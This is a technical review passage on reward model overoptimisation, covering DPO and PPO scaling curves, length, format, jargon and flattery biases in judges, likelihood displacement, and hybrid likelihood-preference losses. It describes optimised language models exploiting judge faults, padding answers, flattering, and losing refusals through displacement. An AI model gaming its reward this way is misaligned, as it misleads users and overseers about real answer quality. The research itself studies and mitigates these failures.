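Measuring the effect of optimisation usually requires a trusted quality score that is not used in the optimisation itself. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide this score, because human ratings would have cost too much. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, set aside a tenth for testing, and trained smaller scoring-head judges, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a language model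 against each small judge and tracked the gold score.

They plotted the gold score against distance from the starting model, with $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence follows from $n$ alone:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The best of 1,000 samples is at a KL of 5.9 and the best of 60,000 at 10. In both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, and two simple formulas fitted the curves:

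$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the judge. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it returns there at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted their results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

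Larger judges and more training pairs gave better gold scores. The size of the language model hardly changed the KL at which the gold score peaked.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the judge's scores can't explain the fall in quality. If the score were true quality plus such noise, searching for higher scores would still raise quality, though more slowly than the score. If quality and noise had equal variances, for example, each extra point of score would bring half a point of quality. The errors must therefore have some other pattern. They may be larger among the unusual answers that a long search reaches.

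One weakness of the design is that the gold model also has a scoring head. If it shares a fault with the small judges, such as a bias towards long answers, padding looks like a real improvement.

### DPO models also get worse with distance

DPO optimises against its judge without a separate search, because its closed-form solution makes the language model optimal for its own reward throughout training. An answer that gains reward by mistake therefore becomes more probable at the same moment. The average reward of the model's own answers equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, so it must rise as the model moves away from the reference, whether or not the answers improve. Judging their quality therefore requires a trusted outside score.

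In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 for that score. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same log ratios. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each method and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

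The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. With loose constraints, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model moved furthest from its reference model and started to decline almost at once. Models trained with IPO declined least, and the largest of them showed little or no over-optimisation.

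The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the match is weak evidence that the two methods fail for the same reason.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether ranking accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting language model. They found little or no relation for DPO and SLiC, and a weak one for IPO that arose only because larger models did better on both measures.

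They attribute the decline to the fact that a finite set of preference pairs only loosely constrains the model. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the reference model considers equally likely. If one annotator preferred A to B and another preferred B to A, the DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probabilities. The loss is therefore the same for a model that gives A and B a probability of one half each and for a model that gives almost all the probability to C, which no annotator has seen, and splits the rest equally between A and B. In a small artificial task with a single training preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to unseen sequences.

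The loss for a scoring head leaves the rewards of unseen answers equally undetermined. Those rewards affect a language model only if a later search finds those answers, whereas under DPO they are part of the language model from the start.

### Length in scoring heads

Researchers have studied length more than any other surface feature in this setting. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained scoring heads on three datasets and optimised 7-billion-parameter Llama models against those heads with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The datasets were WebGPT, which contains human comparisons of answers to general questions; Stack, which ranks technical answers by upvotes; and RLCD, which contains dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

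To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. They also ran PPO with a reward that depended only on length. The win rates below show how often simulated annotators preferred each optimised model's answers to those of its starting point.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
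| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Training pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The WebGPT column shows that a scoring head can strongly amplify a weak pattern. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the training pairs, yet the learned reward correlated with length at 0.72, and nearly all of the reward gained in PPO came from longer answers. Singhal and colleagues traced this to training, where the judges gave the two answers in most pairs similar scores and the pairs they ranked with confidence were mostly ones where the longer answer had won. When they were confidently wrong, they had usually picked the longer answer.

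The length-only reward did about as well as the learned ones. A bias in the simulated annotators may explain part of this, but not all of it. On WebGPT, the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight samples gave 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to add description to become longer.

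Balancing the training data, so that long and short answers won equally often, had mixed results. On Stack, the balanced judge led to answers averaging 148 tokens, and the annotators preferred them to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the balanced judge was barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

### Length in a sum of log ratios

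Length affects the likelihood-ratio reward more directly, because every token adds a term. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an average log ratio of 0.02 per token, an answer of 100 tokens gets a reward of 0.2 and one of 400 tokens gets 0.8. The gap of 0.6 implies a 65% preference for the longer answer, even though its tokens score no higher on average. If the average were negative, the shorter answer would get the higher reward, as in the earlier mathematics example.

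When the trained model wrote the answer, the expected log ratio at each position is the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the reference model's, which can't be negative. Longer answers from the trained model therefore tend to score higher, even if training taught it nothing about length. If the reference model wrote the answer, the expected log ratio can't be positive.

This arithmetic may help explain a result that surprised Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models with DPO on the HH-RLHF dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the datasets, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward on answers that the DPO models wrote themselves.

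Park and colleagues interpret this as a bias that appears outside the training distribution. Some of it would appear in any summed log ratio, so the length of the DPO models' answers is better evidence that they exploited length. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the dialogue data, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. From these small differences, the models learned to write answers about twice as long.

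For scoring heads, length explains about 52%, 30% and 45% of the variance, based on squaring the correlations that Singhal and colleagues report. The comparison is rough and uncontrolled because the models, data and sampling all differ, but it provides no evidence that likelihood ratios depend on length more than scoring heads do.

Rafailov and colleagues ran the same regression on models of different sizes. Length explained more of the reward in smaller models and under tighter KL constraints. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest features first.

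#### Charging for length or dividing by it

Park and colleagues correct for length by subtracting a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the original objective. Repeating the DPO derivation then adds one term to the gap inside the loss:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} + \alpha\big(|y^+| - |y^-|\big)\right)$$

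Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If $\alpha = 0.01$ and the chosen answer is 20 tokens longer than the rejected one, the extra term is 0.2. Length already accounts for part of the preference, so the push on a tied pair falls from 0.50 to 0.45. If the chosen answer is 20 tokens shorter, the push rises to 0.55.

Among models whose answers had similar lengths, the length penalty raised win rates by close to 20% on dialogues and 15% on summaries. On the dialogues, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, by which time its answers were almost twice as long as at the start. The model trained with the penalty kept improving for two passes. Rafailov and colleagues tried the same penalty on summaries, but the win rate still fell at high KL, so length can't be the only feature that these models exploit. The penalty may even have made the fall worse.

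*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes how the likelihood of an answer enters the loss, and reports better performance with outputs 10% to 40% shorter.

Another option is to divide the summed log ratio by the number of tokens. The table shows all three scores for invented answers, with $\beta = 0.1$ for the two sums and a penalty of 0.002 per token. "Neutral" tokens have a log ratio of zero.

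| Answer | Tokens | Summed log ratio | Reward from the sum | Average log ratio | Sum with a charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Long | 400 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Short, plus 100 neutral tokens | 200 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| Poor | 100 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.02 | −0.4 |
| Poor, plus 100 neutral tokens | 200 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.01 | −0.6 |

Dividing the summed reward by length removes the advantage of long answers, but padding now raises the score of a poor answer because it dilutes the negative terms. The average also favours short answers with a few strongly rewarded words. Subtracting a fixed amount per token always penalises padding, but someone has to choose the amount.

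Averaging the log ratio over 100 tokens gives a hundredth of the sum, so $\beta$ has to be about 100 times larger to produce the same gap. Averaging also means that the trained model is no longer optimal for the reward the judge outputs, because the DPO derivation applies to the whole log ratio.

### Format, jargon and flattery

Optimisers exploit format as readily as length. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that biased examples with particular format patterns shifted a reward model significantly even when they made up less than 1% of the training data. Best-of-n sampling, DPO and PPO all exploited the bias easily, especially in versions that sampled new answers during training. Filtering the data did not remove the problem.

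*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature and change as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four scoring-head reward models judged the same pairs, as did three commercial language models asked for a verdict.

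Averaged across the five features, exaggerating a feature had a correlation of $-0.12$ with human choices and $+0.36$ with those of a reward model. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Lists were less of a problem because both the reward models and the annotators usually preferred them, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs.

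People and the scoring heads both chose the flattering answer about half of the time, while the language models that gave verdicts chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Matching the human rate doesn't make the scoring heads accurate on this feature, because they often chose flattering answers in different cases than people did and disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs.

Preference data may favour flattery less consistently than length. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. These findings are somewhat reassuring about the data, but WebGPT's preference for long answers was also slight before training and optimisation amplified it.

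Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases by training on extra pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the judges already chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did and the extra training widened that gap. The study used fixed pairs and included no likelihood-ratio judges, so we can't tell from it which kind of reward would lead an optimised model to flatter more.

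### Searching every one-word answer

A search over one-word answers can be exhaustive. Christian and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary with ten leading scoring-head reward models, which finds each model's true maximum over single-token answers. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a judge built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. A judge from the same developer, trained on the same preferences but built on Llama, scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

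The pattern held across the ten judges. On average, five of the top ten tokens for the Gemma judges concerned relationships and none concerned individual achievement. For the Llama judges, an average of 3.67 concerned relationships and 2.33 concerned individual achievement. When Christian and colleagues trained their own judges, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed with more data, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Judges built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training.

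These highest-scoring answers reflect the starting model's values, but they are sensible. The raw log ratio of two models did worse, giving extreme scores to junk tokens.

The closed-form solution from the DPO derivation shows when such tokens would matter. Suppose a developer runs reinforcement learning on a likelihood-ratio reward with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$. The optimal model is

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta/\lambda}$$

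At $\lambda = \beta$ the result is the DPO model, so a perfect optimiser would change nothing. With a weaker penalty, the result goes beyond the DPO model in the same direction. For example, DPO might raise a word's probability from 0.25 to 0.50 and a junk token's from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-8}$.

| Penalty | Weight of the word | Weight of the junk token |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = \beta$ | 0.5 | 0.00000001 |
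| $\lambda = \beta/2$ | 1 | 0.00001 |
| $\lambda = \beta/4$ | 4 | 10 |

At a quarter of the original penalty, the junk token becomes 2.5 times as probable as the word. The change is sudden, and a test on ordinary pairs wouldn't reveal the risk because the token almost never appears in them. However, Christian and colleagues compared separately trained models, whereas a DPO model starts as a copy of its reference, so thousandfold changes in the probabilities of rare tokens should be less common. A scoring head could also overrate a junk token, but its reward doesn't involve dividing one tiny probability by another.

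### Separating the reward from the training method

Comparing a DPO model with a PPO model doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two methods also differ in the answers they train on. Standard DPO uses a static dataset, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, whereas reinforcement learning samples new answers. Sampling gives the optimiser more chances to find a fault in the judge, which is consistent with the stronger format exploitation in methods that sample during training. But a fixed dataset provides no correction when training makes answers outside it more probable.

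The methods also control distance from the reference model differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes DPO as solving for the optimum under one specific KL constraint, which $\beta$ sets in advance. In practice the distance also depends on how long training lasts. Once a DPO model ranks every training pair correctly, it can still lower the loss by widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers, which can move it further from the reference. PPO usually applies its KL penalty to newly sampled answers. Gao and colleagues found in their PPO experiments that the penalty worked like early stopping, since models at the same KL had the same gold score with or without it.

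Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare optimisation methods. A DPO curve and a PPO curve plotted against KL could therefore differ even if the two judges had identical faults.

Lin and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained both judges on UltraFeedback, starting from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A DPO model then wrote eight answers to each new prompt, one of the judges picked the best and the worst, and another round of DPO used those pairs as training data. Only the judge differed between the two runs. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark that corrects for length.

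| Judge | Before DPO | After DPO | First extra round | Second extra round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring head | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The extra rounds added 3.8 points with the scoring head and 1.0 with the likelihood ratio. This difference is good evidence that the scoring head was more useful for mild optimisation, and it agrees with Swamy and colleagues' finding that a scoring head was better at picking the best of many summaries. Both win rates were still rising when the experiment ended, so the result isn't evidence about over-optimisation. Lin and colleagues don't report KL, raw length or format for these models.

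Two other differences could explain the scoring head's lead. The scoring head was more accurate on familiar pairs (77.5% against 74.8%). The likelihood-ratio judge was also grading answers from the same model that defines its reward. That model had already adapted to the judge's preferences, including the mistaken ones, whereas the scoring head provided a separate assessment.

In *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran reinforcement learning directly on a log ratio for tutoring, document writing and medical advice. The rewards of individual tokens were unstable, with high values moving between words such as "with" and "please" during training. Adding them up over each turn of the conversation gave much steadier rewards and better results. However, this judge learned from scores for whole conversations and kept training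 alongside the language model, so the study doesn't show how well a fixed judge trained on preference pairs would withstand optimisation.

A decisive experiment would combine Lin and colleagues' shared data with Gao and colleagues' curves. Researchers would train both judges from the same language model on the same preferences, stopping at points where the judges are equally accurate on held-out pairs. They would then optimise the untouched reference model against each judge, which avoids using the DPO model's own reward to score its answers.

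Best-of-n sampling is the natural first step because both judges can choose from the same sampled answers, and the KL is then the same for both, since it depends only on $n$. Reinforcement learning with several penalty strengths would follow. For the likelihood ratio, the run with $\lambda = \beta$ should reproduce the DPO model, so it tests whether the optimiser works. At each step the researchers would record length, formatting and agreement with the user alongside quality. People or checkable tasks should supply the quality score, since a gold model with a scoring head might share the scoring-head judge's errors and hide them.

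If quality peaked earlier for the likelihood ratio, the likely cause would be the form of the score. If the two curves matched, the differences between DPO and PPO models would more likely come from sampling and KL control. Adding a length-normalised ratio to the comparison would show how much of any gap comes from summing over tokens.

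## Training on both text likelihood and preference labels

Adding a text-likelihood term to a judge's loss can test classifier theory's predictions about fitting criteria, because it changes the criterion and can leave the form of the score unchanged. Comparing a DPO judge with a scoring head doesn't test them, because both judges learn from preference labels alone. If the theory applies to preference judges, the term should help most when preference data are scarce. If the protection against shortcuts applies too, the term should also make a judge less dependent on wording. Researchers have tried such terms in preference training, though mostly for other reasons.

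### Two sets of parameters joined by a prior

Hybrids of the two criteria are older than language model judges. Raina, Shen and colleagues (2003), in *Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Models*, fitted most of a classifier's parameters generatively and a small remainder discriminatively. Others maximised a weighted average of the two log likelihoods. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, replaced that average with a single probabilistic model. It uses the two parameter sets that Minka had proposed, $\theta$ for predicting labels and $\theta'$ for describing inputs, and ties them together with a prior:

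$$p(\theta, \theta') \;\propto\; p(\theta)\,p(\theta')\,\frac{1}{\sigma}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A distance of 1 between the two sets lowers the log probability by 50 at $\sigma = 0.1$, but by only 0.005 at $\sigma = 10$. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the sets must be equal, which gives the generative classifier. As $\sigma$ grows without limit, they become independent, which gives the discriminative classifier.

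A companion paper, *Generative or Discriminative? Getting the Best of Both Worlds* (Bishop and Lasserre, 2007), explains why an intermediate value can work best. If the model matches the data, independent parameters only add uncertainty. If it doesn't, forcing the two parameter sets to be equal makes the label predictions worse, because the model describes the inputs poorly. But full independence wastes unlabelled examples, which directly influence only $\theta'$ and can affect $\theta$ only through the prior.

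They demonstrated this with two classes of points in a plane, both stretched horizontally, and a model that wrongly assumed round classes. Each class had 200 training points, only two of them labelled. The generative fit produced a boundary at right angles to the correct one. The discriminative fit used only the four labelled points and did not capture the shape of the classes. Accuracy was highest for fits between these two. The same happened when they sorted photographs into eight categories with labels for 40 of 400 training images.

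Unlabelled data contributed much of the benefit in both experiments. Preference judges may already have much of this benefit without a likelihood term, because they start from pretrained language models. The prior is also hard to reuse. *Hybrid VAE* (2017) argues that the distance between two neural networks' parameters is not a useful measure of how differently they behave. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs. The methods for preference learning instead train shared parameters on a sum of losses, which is closer to the older weighted average.

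### How DPO can make chosen answers less probable

The DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer loses probability faster. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The table gives the largest drops in their one-word experiments, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
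|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | A variant of "No", but also "Yes" |

The first case is harmless because the model still agrees. In the other two, the chosen and rejected words mean nearly the same thing, and some of the probability went to words with a different or opposite meaning.

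For longer answers, they add up the hidden representations before each token to get $H^+$ for the chosen answer and $H^-$ for the rejected one, then calculate

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

When models were trained on groups of 512 chat pairs with different values of this score, the chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict this drop. The score tends to be high when the rejected answer is longer, because almost all the inner products are positive and a longer answer contributes more of them. Length can therefore affect how DPO changes probabilities even when it is unrelated to quality.

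Displacement can make a model less safe. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another, and probability moved to answers that complied. This is a failure in generation, and the model could still rank the pairs correctly.

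### Adding the likelihood of chosen answers to DPO

A direct remedy is to reward the model for making chosen answers probable. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{|y^+|}$$

where $|y^+|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha = 1$ in their experiments. *Unintentional Unalignment* shows what such a term does when training on a single pair. With weight $\lambda$ and no division by length, it adds $\lambda \lVert \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \rVert^2$ to the rate at which the chosen answer's log probability changes. This quantity is never negative, so the term always pushes upwards, though DPO's downward push can still be stronger.

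Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive a similar loss from a worst-case argument. They look for the language model that does best against an adversarial reward function, which fits the preference data but keeps the expected reward low. Under some conditions, this search reduces to DPO plus a likelihood term. This term addresses the problem, described by Rafailov and colleagues, that the DPO loss does not determine the probability of unseen answers. In an example where the data compare two answers and omit a third, worse one, a model can minimise the DPO loss and still give the third answer half the time. Adding the likelihood term moves all the probability to the preferred answer.

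Pang and colleagues tested their loss on grade-school math problems. They sampled 30 solutions to each from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and paired correct solutions with incorrect ones.

| Training on these solutions | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Likelihood of correct solutions | 65.2% |
| Both | 73.1% |

Three more rounds of sampling and training raised the accuracy to 81.6%. As in the classical experiments, training on both objectives worked better than training on either alone. But these figures measure how well the model solves problems, not how well its likelihood ratio ranks solutions. The gap between chosen and rejected log probabilities kept widening with or without the extra term, so there is no sign that the term improved the judge. The study also did not test reworded solutions.

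Preventing the fall in probability is not always necessary, and other changes can help more. *AIPO* (2024) describes a DPO variant that kept improving while both answers lost probability, and adds a likelihood term mainly as a precaution against instability. In the refusal experiment, a likelihood term prevented the drop, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised refusal rates more. The combined loss is still easy to use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as a setting in the TRL training library, with the two parts weighted equally.

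The likelihood term could even increase a judge's dependence on wording. In the earlier one-word example, DPO on a frozen network left "sure" and "nope" tied after training on "yes" over "no". A step on the likelihood of "yes" also lowers the score of every other word, in proportion to its probability. "Sure" starts at 0.37 and "nope" at 0.10, so with the same step size and a weight of 1, "sure" falls about 0.03 behind "nope". If the step can also change the prompt's representation, that change favours words similar to "yes", which gives "sure" an advantage of about 0.07. "Sure" therefore ends up ahead in this example, but the balance could differ in a real model, and none of these studies measured it.

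### Training a scoring head's network to keep predicting text

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, add a text loss to a scoring-head judge. They keep the language model's original output layer next to the new head, so both use the same hidden representations, and train with

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)\big)$$

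Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss. For a long answer, the text loss is almost the same as $-\beta \ln \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, an ordinary likelihood loss. With the default values, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an answer with a log probability of $-200$ adds 0.2 to the total loss, while a pair with tied scores adds about 0.69. Only the scoring head produces the reward, so the text loss affects judgments only through the representations.

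The main reason given for the design is that a randomly initialised head can distort what the network learned in pretraining. With 8,000 training pairs, an ordinary scoring head reached 65.1% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A head on a frozen network reached 68.8%, and one trained with the text loss reached 71.9%.

The table shows results for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on larger training sets. "Familiar" pairs come from the same collection as the training data. MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot answers.

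| Training pairs | Judge | Familiar | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Scoring head | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | With DPO loss | 73.8% | 79.2% | 73.4% |
| 400,000 | With text loss | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Scoring head | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | With DPO loss | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| 40,000 | With text loss | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The rows with a DPO loss serve as a control, because they also train the output layer but fit only preference labels. With 400,000 pairs, the DPO loss did about as well as the text loss, so modelling the text was not what mattered with that much data. With 40,000 pairs, the text loss did clearly better on HHH-Alignment. Classifier theory would predict this pattern for a generative term, but better-preserved features would explain it just as well.

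Yang and colleagues write that their method helps prevent overfitting to spurious features, but their evidence is overall accuracy and optimisation results, which don't isolate the effects of length, format or wording. On RewardBench, adding the text loss raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge with a linear head from 68.2% to 78.3% after training on 40,000 pairs. Most of the improvement came from the reasoning part, which rose from 57.9% to 82.5%, while the difficult chat part rose only from 50.7% to 52.4%. The reasoning part includes the mathematics pairs in which format can reveal the correct solution. Label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence without modelling text, also reached 79.7% on the reasoning part.

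The optimisation results are encouraging. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 samples, the 7-billion-parameter judge with the text loss reached a gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary head. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the gold score kept rising with the new judge but soon began to fall with the ordinary ones. But the gold model was another reward model trained on the full preference collection, so it could share the judges' biases.

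A judge can become more accurate on average without relying less on shortcuts. On CivilComments, teaching a classifier to predict the text before the label did not improve accuracy on the worst-performing group. A direct test would be to train judges with and without the text loss, score the paraphrased and translated answers from Razin and colleagues with each, and compare how much their accuracy drops.

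### Later work turns to verdicts and reasoning

Newer reward models have mostly used other methods. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) argues that a single label for each whole answer limits how well methods like that of Yang and colleagues can generalise. *GRAM* (2025) reports that scoring heads did better than "generative" judges on familiar data but worse on new data. These judges read two answers and predict a verdict, so the result isn't evidence about modelling the answers' text.

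Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, train one model to give an immediate verdict, A or B, and to reason first when it is unsure. If $z$ is the correct verdict and $\bar z$ the wrong one, the loss for immediate verdicts is

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\pi_\theta(z) - \pi_\theta(\bar z)\big) - \lambda \ln\big(\pi_\theta(A) + \pi_\theta(B)\big)$$

The second term resembles a likelihood term, but it only keeps the model from giving probability to anything other than the two verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter judge scored 80.3% on RM-Bench when it answered immediately and 88.2% when it always reasoned first. Because RM-Bench varies the style of answers, it comes closer to measuring reliance on surface features than the earlier studies do. However, the main results average over pairs where style helps and pairs where it misleads, and the comparison tests the effect of reasoning rather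 than text likelihood.

### Why chosen answers alone are not enough

A generative judge would also need a model of rejected answers. Pang and colleagues trained without one, using only the likelihood of correct solutions, and found that incorrect solutions also became more probable and stayed close in probability to the correct ones. Correct and incorrect solutions share much of their wording and layout, and likelihood training makes all of these shared features more probable.

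The earlier derivation for two separately fitted models makes the problem precise. With $\pi$ for the distribution of answers in the dataset and $w$ for their win rates, a model that learned the chosen answers perfectly would have the log ratio

$$\ln \frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \ln 2 + \ln w(y) + \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The last term raises the score of any text that is typical of the dataset, regardless of whether it wins. If two answers have win rates of 0.7 and 0.3, their scores differ by 0.85 from win rate alone. But if the weaker answer has a style that is ten times as common in the dataset as under the reference model, it gains 2.30 and scores higher. Dividing by a model of the rejected answers would cancel $\pi$ and remove this advantage. A reference model that matched the dataset would also remove it, but preference datasets often contain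 answers from many other models. Adding the DPO loss does not reliably help, because the effect of a style shared by both answers in a training pair cancels in the gap.

A closer analogue of the classical hybrid would train one language model with two labels, "good" and "bad", placed before the answer. The judge's reward would be $r(x,y) = \ln p(y \mid x, \text{good}) - \ln p(y \mid x, \text{bad})$, and the loss would be

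$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(r) - \alpha\big[\ln p(y^+ \mid x, \text{good}) + \ln p(y^- \mid x, \text{bad})\big]$$

This judge is discriminative at $\alpha = 0$ and generative at $\alpha = 1$, but its score has the same form throughout. Researchers could train it at several values of $\alpha$ and on several amounts of data, then test it on original and paraphrased answers. If classifier theory applies, the best $\alpha$ should fall as the number of preference pairs grows. If modelling both classes reduces reliance on surface features, judges with a higher $\alpha$ should lose less accuracy on the paraphrases.
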